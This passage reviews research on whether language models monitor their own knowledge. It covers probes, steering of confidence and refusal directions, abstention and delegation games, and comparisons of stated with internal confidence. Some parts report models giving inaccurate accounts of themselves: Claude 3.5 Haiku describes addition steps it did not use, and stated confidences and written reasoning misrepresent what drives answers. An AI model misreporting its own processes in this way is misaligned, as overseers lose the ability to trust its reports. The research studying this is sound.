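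Kim and Moon trained linear probes on three of the models, using hidden states from before the model solved anything. On 31 kinds of tasks, the partial correlations were −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22, and no interval lay entirely above zero. On images with different levels of blur, noise and similar changes, only the probe for GLM-4.6V-Flash showed a signal, with a correlation of +0.44. But probes on the other two models' states predicted GLM's weaknesses nearly as well, at +0.35 and +0.33. Using GLM's own states gave an advantage of +0.09, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.28. This result comes from one model with about 70 image conditions to train on, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage.

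Once a model begins to answer, its responses provide a modest amount of information about it that other models' answers do not. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of the same kind and averaged the probability it gave its own answers. This average tracked the model's individual strengths and weaknesses, with a mean partial correlation of +0.26 across 26 open-weight models (interval 0.18 to 0.34). The probabilities that other models gave their own answers on the same questions had a correlation of −0.01 with those strengths and weaknesses. The information comes from output probabilities during attempts, not from hidden states before them.

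### Specific to models, or to one model

These results bear on Lugoloobi and colleagues' claim that models encode a "model-specific" notion of difficulty. Their probe for GPT-OSS-20B's success detected more than how hard questions are for humans, but it might still have detected how hard they are for language models in general, rather than for GPT-OSS-20B in particular.

A cross-model test would settle whether the signal is about the model or the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not include one, but Ashuach and colleagues ran it on MATH, using models similar in size to some of Lugoloobi's, and found that a model's own states had no advantage over another model's. Until someone repeats the test on the AMC problems, it is safer to assume that the probes mostly detect how difficult a question is for language models in general, and perhaps to a small extent how difficult it is for the individual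 model.

Much the same pattern appears when researchers ask models whether they can answer a question. In *LLM Metacognition*, Moran, Whiting and Yao found that the yes-or-no replies of 19 models largely follow one shared scale of difficulty.

### Feelings of knowing as inferences

A signal inferred from features of the question could still be metacognitive, because human metacognition may work by inference too.

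In the 1990s the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from what comes to mind when people try to remember it, not from checking whether the answer is in memory. They may recall fragments, such as a first letter or a related name. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling, even if the fragments are wrong. The feeling is still a fairly good guide, because what comes to mind is more often right than wrong.

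Koriat's account would predict errors like the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. It also implies that a signal can be metacognitive despite such errors.

A model may have metacognition even if its internal signal predicts its performance less well than a measure of question difficulty does. In the experiment by Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, such a measure predicted students' performance better than their own feelings of knowing did, and nobody takes this to mean that students lack metacognition. The students' own feelings did predict their performance better than other people's feelings did. Language models' hidden states narrowly pass a comparable test on factual questions where models disagree.

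On this view, the source of the cues matters. A long question with many numbers looks hard to anyone, so a person who relies on those features is judging the question. How quickly an answer comes to mind, however, depends on the person. Some cues for language models seem to be at least partly internal in this way. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power remained on factual questions and on MATH, so familiarity with the subject matter, which depends on what the model has read, is probably an important cue.

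Language models are trained on much the same text, which makes the cross-model results harder to interpret. Two students who attended the same lectures will find the same exam questions familiar, so either one's feeling of knowing will predict the other's marks, even though each relies on her own memory. Similarly, Llama's hidden states could predict Qwen's success even if each model's signal came entirely from its own retrieval. A failure to find privileged access is therefore evidence against a signal that is unique to the model, but much weaker evidence against one that the model's own processing produces.

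To separate these possibilities, a researcher could change what one model knows without changing the questions, for example by training Qwen, but not Llama, on facts about a few hundred obscure towns. A probe fitted before this training should then give higher scores to the same questions about those towns if it tracks Qwen's own retrieval, but not if it detects only features of the question. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar increase when they added a relevant article to the prompt, but this also changed the text.

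## Whether the model acts on the signal

A signal that comes from a model's own retrieval may still have no effect on what the model does. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states, can test for an effect. In a convincing experiment, raising the signal makes the model answer more questions and lowering it makes the model decline more. Random vectors of the same length should not have these effects, and neither should directions for unrelated properties, such as the politeness of a text. The random vectors need testing because disrupting a model may be enough to make it refuse.

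A direction could pass all these tests without tracking what the model knows. A model that can write "I don't know" must have some internal direction that makes it write those words, and steering along it will produce refusals whatever the model knows. A direction that tracks knowledge must also predict whether the model answers correctly without steering.

Adding a vector shows only that a signal can change behaviour. Researchers remove the signal to test whether the behaviour normally depends on it. If h is the hidden state and d is the signal's direction, scaled to length 1, replacing h with h − (h·d)d removes the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model's refusals don't change, either the model doesn't use d or it can get the same information from other directions.

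### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran several of these tests on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any one hidden state. Researchers call each item in the list a latent, and a latent is active when its coefficient is above zero.

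The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. Each latent then received a score for each type of name:

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

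They chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so a latent that worked only for songs would not be chosen. Reversing the subtraction gave a latent for known names. The unknown-name latent is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The known-name latent is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues found the known-name and unknown-name latents in the base model, which has no training as a chatbot, and then used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of the questions. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost all of them, while adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. As a control, they repeated the steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. When they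 changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

Steering could also cause the wrong behaviour. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

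The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so steering alone is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Removing the direction is better evidence because it doesn't push the hidden states to unusual lengths, although the researchers used random latents as a control only when adding a direction. They chose the non-random latents because these separated known from unknown names in a model that had not yet learned to refuse, so the unknown-name latent is unlikely to be just a direction for refusing.

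The experiment shows that the model uses the signal, but the signal may still represent obscurity in general rather than what this particular model knows, since a player unknown to Gemma is probably unknown to Llama too.

The same directions also affected how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them retrieve facts from the tokens of a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. The researchers reduced this attention, even for known names, by adding the unknown-name direction, and increased it by adding the known-name direction.

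### How a familiar name leads to a made-up answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

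The circuit can fail without any steering. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The refusal features start out active, as they do for any question. Karpathy appears often in the training data, so the features for familiar names become active and suppress the refusal. Attention heads then search the information about him for a paper title. The model may have no title firmly linked to his name, but it does link him with neural networks and image recognition, so a famous title from that field is a likely continuation.

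The error arises because a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. The signal that suppresses refusal responds to Karpathy's name, but the question is about one of his papers. The false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, one of the associated hallucinations studied by Cheang and colleagues, fits the same pattern. The circuit explains invented facts about obscure people less well, because their names should leave the refusal in place. Those errors suggest that some models' default refusal is weak. The evidence for the circuit comes from detailed analysis of individual prompts, so it doesn't show what share of a model's errors arise this way.

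### Four phases of abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to answer a question. They converted 1,000 short factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

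In phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. To see what predicted its abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted the model

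P(abstain) = sigmoid(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

where confidence comes from phase 1 and difficulty is the share of 20 other runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. When they added measures of the question's topic and of how easily Wikipedia could supply the answer, confidence still had about ten times the standardised effect of any other predictor (0.99). GPT-4o's abstentions therefore followed its confidence on the question in front of it much more closely than its usual success rate on that question.

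They also estimated an implicit threshold of 77%, the confidence at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer and to abstain. This figure depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. When confidence is the only predictor, β₀ is 2.75 and β_C is −4.87, which puts the threshold at 2.75 / 4.87, or 56%. They estimated 38% for Gemma.

Phase 2 shows a correlation, so phase 3 tested whether the relationship was causal by steering Gemma, the model whose hidden states the researchers had examined. From questions Gemma answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred that answer only slightly. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions, scaling it to at most 6% of the hidden state's usual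 length.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. At full strength, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. General disruption is unlikely to explain these results, because the vector was so small and the two directions had opposite effects. However, the comparison was only with the unsteered model, and also testing random vectors of the same length would have made the comparison stronger.

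More seriously, the vector does not isolate confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the vector also contains whatever makes Gemma more likely to pick the fifth option. Steering along it would therefore change abstentions even if confidence played no part.

They tried to separate the possibilities with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes. The analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. A shift of probability away from abstaining is therefore almost the same as abstaining less, and explains little about why Gemma abstains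 less.

In phase 4, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence had about as large an effect as the threshold (standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03). But GPT-4o did not apply the rule as instructed. In percentage points, the fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

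1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. When it was 60% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 10%. Gemma rarely abstained under the original instruction, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings of it. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at the 100% threshold, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

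The phases together support the conclusion better than any one of them does alone. Confidence measured before the model could abstain predicted abstention, steering changed whether the model abstained, and changing the instruction shifted the decision without removing the influence of confidence. The confidence a model stated when asked about its answer, a separate measure, also helped predict abstention in all four models.

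But the signal that models act on may be poor. Gemma's phase 1 confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, although the researchers report 0.81 for the calibration questions. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer reached only 0.59 and added no information about correctness that helped predict abstention. Gemma seems to decline when it is unsure, but it is often unsure about questions it would answer correctly.

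### Directions that carry over to other decisions

If a model monitors its uncertainty, the same signal should affect more than one kind of decision. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tests this in a larger open-weight model. It starts from directions in the hidden states that track the model's uncertainty between the options of a factual multiple-choice question. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence and to delegation, in which the model passes a question on instead of answering it.

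Steering along these directions changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects, and the paper concludes that the directions are enough to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. The model may hold the same information in several directions, so the others could still influence delegation after one is removed.

Finding the directions using uncertainty about answers rather than refusals avoids the main weakness of Gemma's steering vector. But the directions also became linked to outputs about abstaining, so part of the effect of steering along them might come from directly making those outputs more likely.

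In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) steered six supposed states in four Qwen3 models and Llama 4 Scout. The states included how capable the model takes itself to be, how much effort it should make, how risky the task is and how expert its audience is. They defined each state by a pair of prompts. For capability, one prompt described the model as a mathematical expert, and the other described it as a small model that often makes mistakes. They trained a probe to tell the two prompts apart and used its direction as the steering vector.

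The probes mostly distinguished the prompts well in the larger Qwen models, but this doesn't show that the models were monitoring themselves. In Qwen3-30B, the probe for effort was perfect at the first layer, where it could probably succeed by detecting words such as "immediately", which indicate that the prompt asks for brevity but not how the model is processing it.

Steering appeared to improve accuracy on GSM8K. Moving Qwen3-14B towards high capability raised it from 25% to 44%, and moving Qwen3-30B towards brevity shortened its answers by 28% and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Both results come from only 16 questions:

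| Model and state | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, capability | 4 of 16 right | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B, capability | 14 of 16 right | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B, brevity | 13 of 16 right | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Each of the two reported gains over the unsteered model was one extra correct answer. Steering towards high capability made the larger model slightly worse. Qwen3-0.6B got 16% of 200 questions right without steering and 17% with it. These results give no good reason to think that steering a model's view of its own ability makes it better at maths.

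The shorter answers are more interesting, but this result also comes from 16 questions, and steering the other way did not make the answers longer. Li and colleagues compared each direction with its opposite and with no steering, but not with random vectors. Their vectors also had a norm of 1, while Ferrando and colleagues used norms of 400 to 550. Hidden states differ in size between models, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but such a small vector may have been too weak to have much effect.

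In the researchers' most quoted negative result, probes detected almost perfectly whether a prompt asked Qwen3-30B to write for an expert or for a child, yet steering along the corresponding direction barely changed its answers. They conclude that the model encodes the intended audience but doesn't act on it, though stronger steering might have had an effect.

### A belief about success that leaves success unchanged

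Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, argue that a model's assessment of a problem is separate from its attempt to solve it. They studied Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Their main probes used 423 problems that a model had solved and 423 that it had not, matched for topic and length. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt classified 70% to 75% of the problems correctly, and non-linear probes did no better.

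They then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at that position, using problems that the probe expected the model to fail:

| Problems | Probe's prediction of success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 0.04 to 0.97 | 8.4% to 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 to 0.95 | 12.6% to 12.8% |
| Programming | 0.08 to 0.96 | 10.9% to 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15 to 0.94 | 13.1% to 13.1% |

The probe's prediction rose greatly, but the model's accuracy did not change. Sanyal and colleagues call the prediction the model's belief that it can solve the problem, and conclude that this belief tracks the reasoning but does not influence it.

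The rise in the prediction follows from arithmetic, though, and doesn't show that the model's belief changed. A probe computes w·h + b, so adding a positive multiple of w to h must raise the result. In the toy example, with h = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the probe gives 0.73. Adding 2w changes h to (4, 0), and the probe gives 0.97. This would happen even if the model didn't use that direction. To show that the belief had changed, the experiment would need some other sign, such as the model declining fewer problems or checking its work less.

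Accuracy on these problems was also unlikely to rise, because the models failed about nine in ten of them and greater confidence doesn't teach a model how to solve a problem. Steering the opposite way on problems the model could solve is a better test because accuracy has room to fall. The researchers report that this had no effect either, which suggests that this direction has little influence on whether the model solves a problem.

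They explain the separation by geometry. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a set of hidden states along its principal directions, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio estimates how many directions the states spread over. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16 / 4 = 4. If one of the variances is 10, the ratio falls to 169 / 103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

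Before the model answered, the ratio was 33.6 for problems it expected to solve and 44.4 for those it expected to fail. During reasoning, it was 16.0 for successful attempts and 17.9 for failed ones. Sanyal and colleagues in one place call the drop between the two stages an order of magnitude, but it is a factor of 2.1 to 2.5. They argue that a push along one direction in the larger space is too small to alter the narrow path the model follows once it starts reasoning.

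The difference in spread may be real but have nothing to do with assessing or solving. Hidden states at the ends of different prompts vary with the subject of each problem, while hidden states during reasoning come from text that repeats many words and formats. This difference in variety could explain the ratio.

The hidden states also fit the space built from prompts until the model started writing, then abruptly switched to fitting the space built from reasoning. But each space should best fit the kind of text it was built from, so a similar switch might appear between any two kinds of text.

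The geometry also fails to predict what happens elsewhere. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues added a single direction at the end of the prompt, which changed the abstention rate by 59.5 percentage points. Evidently, one dimension can control the output even when there are many. The effect depends on whether later layers use the direction, which the participation ratio does not measure.

### Whether to answer and how well

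The abstention experiment and the solvability experiment measured different kinds of control. A decision to abstain can depend on one comparison at the end of the prompt. Solving a problem requires facts or methods the model must already have, and changing its confidence does not supply them. The same signal could therefore strongly affect whether a model answers but have almost no effect on how well it answers.

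Gemma's steering results show both effects at once. The shares of right and wrong answers below follow from the published abstention rates and accuracies:

| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

High-confidence steering added 30 percentage points of right answers and 29 points of wrong ones. About half of the additional answers were therefore right, a rate not much lower than Gemma's when it was most cautious. The signal strongly affected how often Gemma answered, but it was not a good guide to which questions Gemma could answer.

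GPT-4o's own abstentions, without any steering, had the same weakness, so a model can act consistently on its confidence and still gain little accuracy from it. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it would otherwise have given the same answers as in phase 1, it would have answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly.

Effort may link the two kinds of control. A model that responded to low confidence by checking its work could improve its answers without any new knowledge. Effort may depend on difficulty, since GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that students find hard. In the studies by Bulut and Kirin, some failed attempts reached an answer unusually early, so a signal that controlled when to stop reasoning could affect accuracy.

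Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models use confidence to decide when to verify a step, backtrack or abandon an approach. The abstention study can't test this because its models answered without being asked to reason first.

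## Whether the model can report the signal

When Mistral 7B gave 1892 as A. A. Milne's birth year, a researcher could have measured its confidence in three ways: by reading a probe's score from the hidden states, by prompting the model for a percentage, or by letting it choose between answering and passing the question to someone else. The percentage is verbalised confidence, meaning confidence expressed in words or numbers. The three measures can disagree, so a model may contain a signal, and even act on it, while its verbalised confidence is misleading.

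A probe's estimate and a model's stated confidence can differ partly because they are learned from different data. Researchers fit a probe to thousands of answers labelled right or wrong. A model learns to talk about confidence mainly from human writing, where "I'm 90% sure" describes the writer's state of mind, not the model's. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that language models' reports about themselves are very unreliable because the models were trained on so much introspective writing that they can imitate it convincingly.

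If the people who rate a chatbot's replies during training prefer confident ones, the model learns to sound confident regardless of what its hidden states contain. Training can also affect the model's choices, since it may teach the model to attempt every question.

Models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When the researchers asked how it had done the addition, it described steps it had not used.

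It is less clear whether stated confidence is generally worse than other measures. The 2025 review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* concludes that confidence computed from token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues that favours stated confidence for models trained on human feedback.

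### Forecasts, probes and outcomes

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a probe, a stated probability and the actual outcome for forecasts of news events. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. One question asks which court will hold a rapper's first hearing. The prompt usually includes several news articles, and the model reasons, answers and states the probability that its answer is right. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. These are the results on new questions, with calibration measured by ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

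| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The forecasting model was overconfident when it stated high confidence. At about 93% stated confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. But its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as the probe did.

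Much of this overconfidence could be corrected without hidden states. Someone with a record of past forecasts and their outcomes could replace every 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44%, which would improve the calibration and leave the ranking unchanged. The probe had already learned from outcomes, but the stated numbers had not been corrected using them, so comparing ECEs favours the probe.

Sarfati and colleagues did make the correction in a test on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected statements had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, a score based on token probabilities.

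They conclude that hidden states contain more information than the model can put into words. The maths results and those for GLM-4.5-Air support this. In some GLM runs, the reasoning revealed the answer or a probability before the point where the probe stopped reading. Without those runs, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111). For the forecasting model, the probe had no lead on the main test set. The model's stated confidence was much worse on a separate set of questions from Al Jazeera, with an AUROC of only 0.587.

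The stated probability also seems to depend little on the reasoning before it. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer immediately, its confidence on each question was nearly the same as after a full chain of reasoning, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Probes on the smaller model already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. The stated probability and the probe results may therefore mostly reflect the question and the articles rather than the particular attempt. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% when they did not.

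The model's written reasoning was a less complete report than its stated probability. When the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompt, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

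### Learning to report a chosen direction

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Someone afraid of spiders might look at pictures of them and try to lower a fear score on a screen. Li, Xiong and colleagues adapted the technique to test whether language models can report or change their own hidden states.

They first chose a direction w in the hidden states of one layer. They then ran a sentence through the model, averaged its hidden states over the sentence's tokens to get h̄, and computed

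score = w·h̄

Each sentence got the label 1 if its score was above a cut-off and 0 if it was below. The sentences came from ETHICS, a collection of first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences in one prompt. Its weights did not change and nothing in the prompt explained the labels, so it had to learn their meaning from the examples.

The model then did one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it received a new sentence and had to predict the label. In the explicit control task, it received a label and had to write a sentence whose hidden states would match that label. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied a label and an unrelated sentence, and the model had to shift its hidden states towards the label while processing that sentence.

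The researchers compared principal components with the direction of a linear probe that detects whether a sentence describes moral behaviour. Principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. The hidden states vary most along the first component and very little along the 512th.

Llama-3.1-8B learned to report the morality direction quickly and more accurately than any of the components. It did better on early components than on late ones. In every case it fell well short of an ideal observer, which achieves the best performance possible with full access to the hidden states. The labels of the late components were therefore predictable in principle, but the model could not learn to predict them well.

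Control followed a similar pattern. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured it as the difference between the average scores when the target was label 1 and when it was label 0, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Control was strongest for the morality direction, and stronger for the second component than for the 512th. It generally increased in later layers and in larger models. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control and almost absent in the early layers.

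The model's control was also imprecise. Prompts that targeted an early component usually moved it less than prompts that targeted other directions did. If the model could find and adjust a particular direction, the prompts targeting that direction should have moved it most.

This is at most a narrow form of self-access. Each label depends only on the sentence, so the model could learn that sentences about helping people get a 1 and sentences about stealing get a 0. A human reader could learn the same rule from the examples without knowing anything about hidden states. That would explain why the morality direction, which has an obvious meaning, was the easiest to report. The researchers do not claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

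Implicit control is better evidence because the sentence is fixed. But any change to the text before a sentence can change the hidden states that the sentence produces. An instruction to imitate the label for stealing may prime the model with the idea of immoral behaviour, which could change the score even if the model isn't monitoring it.

A cross-model comparison would help here too. Researchers could compute labels from Llama's hidden states and ask Qwen to predict them from the same examples. Llama would have privileged access only if it predicted the labels better than an equally capable Qwen model. The experiment also concerned morality, and Li, Xiong and colleagues leave confidence judgments to future work, so their results do not show whether a model can report a direction that tracks its own chance of being right. In the published abstract, they conclude that models can monitor "only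 a small subset" of their activations, but even this claim may be too strong.

### Choosing whether to delegate

Animals cannot state their confidence, so psychologists let them decline difficult trials and look at which ones they decline. Ackerman adapted this idea for language models in the Delegate Game. The game needs no access to hidden states, so he could test 17 models from the major developers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

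The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model first answered all of them in a baseline test. As Ackerman describes it, the game opened with a record of the model and a simulated teammate each answering 50 questions, with feedback on the teammate's answers. The model then chose whether to answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's total. A model that monitors its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

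Ackerman used partial correlation to measure the relationship between choices and baseline results, controlling for surface cues such as the topic, the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

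Many models had a statistically significant correlation, but none was above 0.3, and few models had a significant correlation on all four sets of questions. Suppose a model gets half the questions right at baseline and delegates half of them. A plain correlation of 0.3 would mean that it delegates 35% of the questions it got right and 65% of those it got wrong.

A low correlation could mean that the model ignores its signal or that the signal is poor. The probabilities that models assigned to their baseline answers separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' choices with the entropy of their baseline answers, which measures uncertainty whether or not the answer was right. The best model's correlation on this measure was nearly 0.5. This suggests that models used their uncertainty more consistently than the first measure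 indicates, but that uncertainty was not a very good guide to their mistakes, as in the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

Surface cues often predicted delegation as well as the model's confidence did, or better. But nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on these.

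Ability alone did not explain the differences between models. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than expected. GPT-5 probably scored poorly because it was so reluctant to delegate. When the prompt allowed Claude Opus 4.1 to explain its choices, its explanations often contradicted one another. OpenAI's models almost always answered more questions than they should have. Some models hesitated to delegate even when the teammate had been right every time.

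Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat either the model or the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science and 8.6 on short factual answers. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and scores were rising with each generation, so current models may do better.

These results do not establish privileged access. The controls omit how often other models answered each question correctly, so a model could do well by recognising questions that are hard for language models in general. Ackerman had every model's baseline answers to the same questions and could have tested this without collecting new data.

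He did address the possibility that when a model must output either an answer or a symbol for delegating, it may delegate when uncertain simply because no answer has a high probability. Some models also succeeded when they only chose whether to answer or delegate, without giving an answer at the same time.

### Predicting its own answer

Knowing that one can answer a question is different from knowing what one will answer. Ackerman tested the second ability in the Second Chance Game. The model sees a question from the baseline test and learns that its earlier answer was wrong, but does not see that answer. It must then give a different one. (Sometimes the earlier answer was actually right.)

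Answers can also change because of small differences in the prompt, so the control prompt says only that the earlier answer was lost. The score is

lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, its lift is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A model that predicted its earlier answers perfectly would score 1, but the best models scored only about 0.5.

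A model could also raise its score by guessing, picking an implausible option or adding randomness. Ackerman used the multiple-choice questions to check for these strategies in the models that returned token probabilities. On both sets of questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain. For instance, when these models changed an answer, they tended to choose the option to which they had given the second-highest probability at baseline.

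A model may not need to predict its answer in any rich sense to do this. If the instruction just makes the model's most likely answer less likely, the model will sometimes give its second choice instead. This would also explain why models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline, since their top two choices would have been closer in probability. Ackerman regards that pattern as a sign that models predict their answers differently from people.

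Other researchers have asked models to predict how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt. According to Ackerman, a team led by Angelica Chen got negative results in 2023, but *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that frontier models could learn the task with fine-tuning. The paper defines introspection as a kind of privileged access. The definition matters because examples of a model's past behaviour could teach it facts about itself that another model could learn just as well from the same examples.

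Later conclusions have been more cautious. Ackerman cites 2025 studies by Lindsey and by Song and colleagues that also found limited, context-dependent introspective abilities. Xiao and colleagues also found no advantage in self-prediction when they compared Qwen and Llama, but their test was weak.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) repeats Fleming and Lau's warning that an easy task can make self-knowledge look better than it is. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of skill at the task by using a version of Fleming and Lau's ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′.

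They turned multiple-choice questions into choices between two options, A and B. Their model of the task assumes that each question produces an internal value x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −d/2 if A is right and d/2 if B is right. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases. The language model answers B when x is above a threshold. A larger d means less overlap between the two distributions and therefore greater skill. The estimate is

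d̂ = Φ⁻¹(share of B questions answered B) − Φ⁻¹(share of A questions answered B)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. If the shares are 84% and 16%, d̂ is about 2.

The language model also gives a confidence for each answer. The researchers then find d*, the skill that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The score is d*/d̂, so if d* is 1.2 in the example, the score is 0.6. These are the averages over eight datasets:

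| Source of confidence | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence, after listing candidate answers | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
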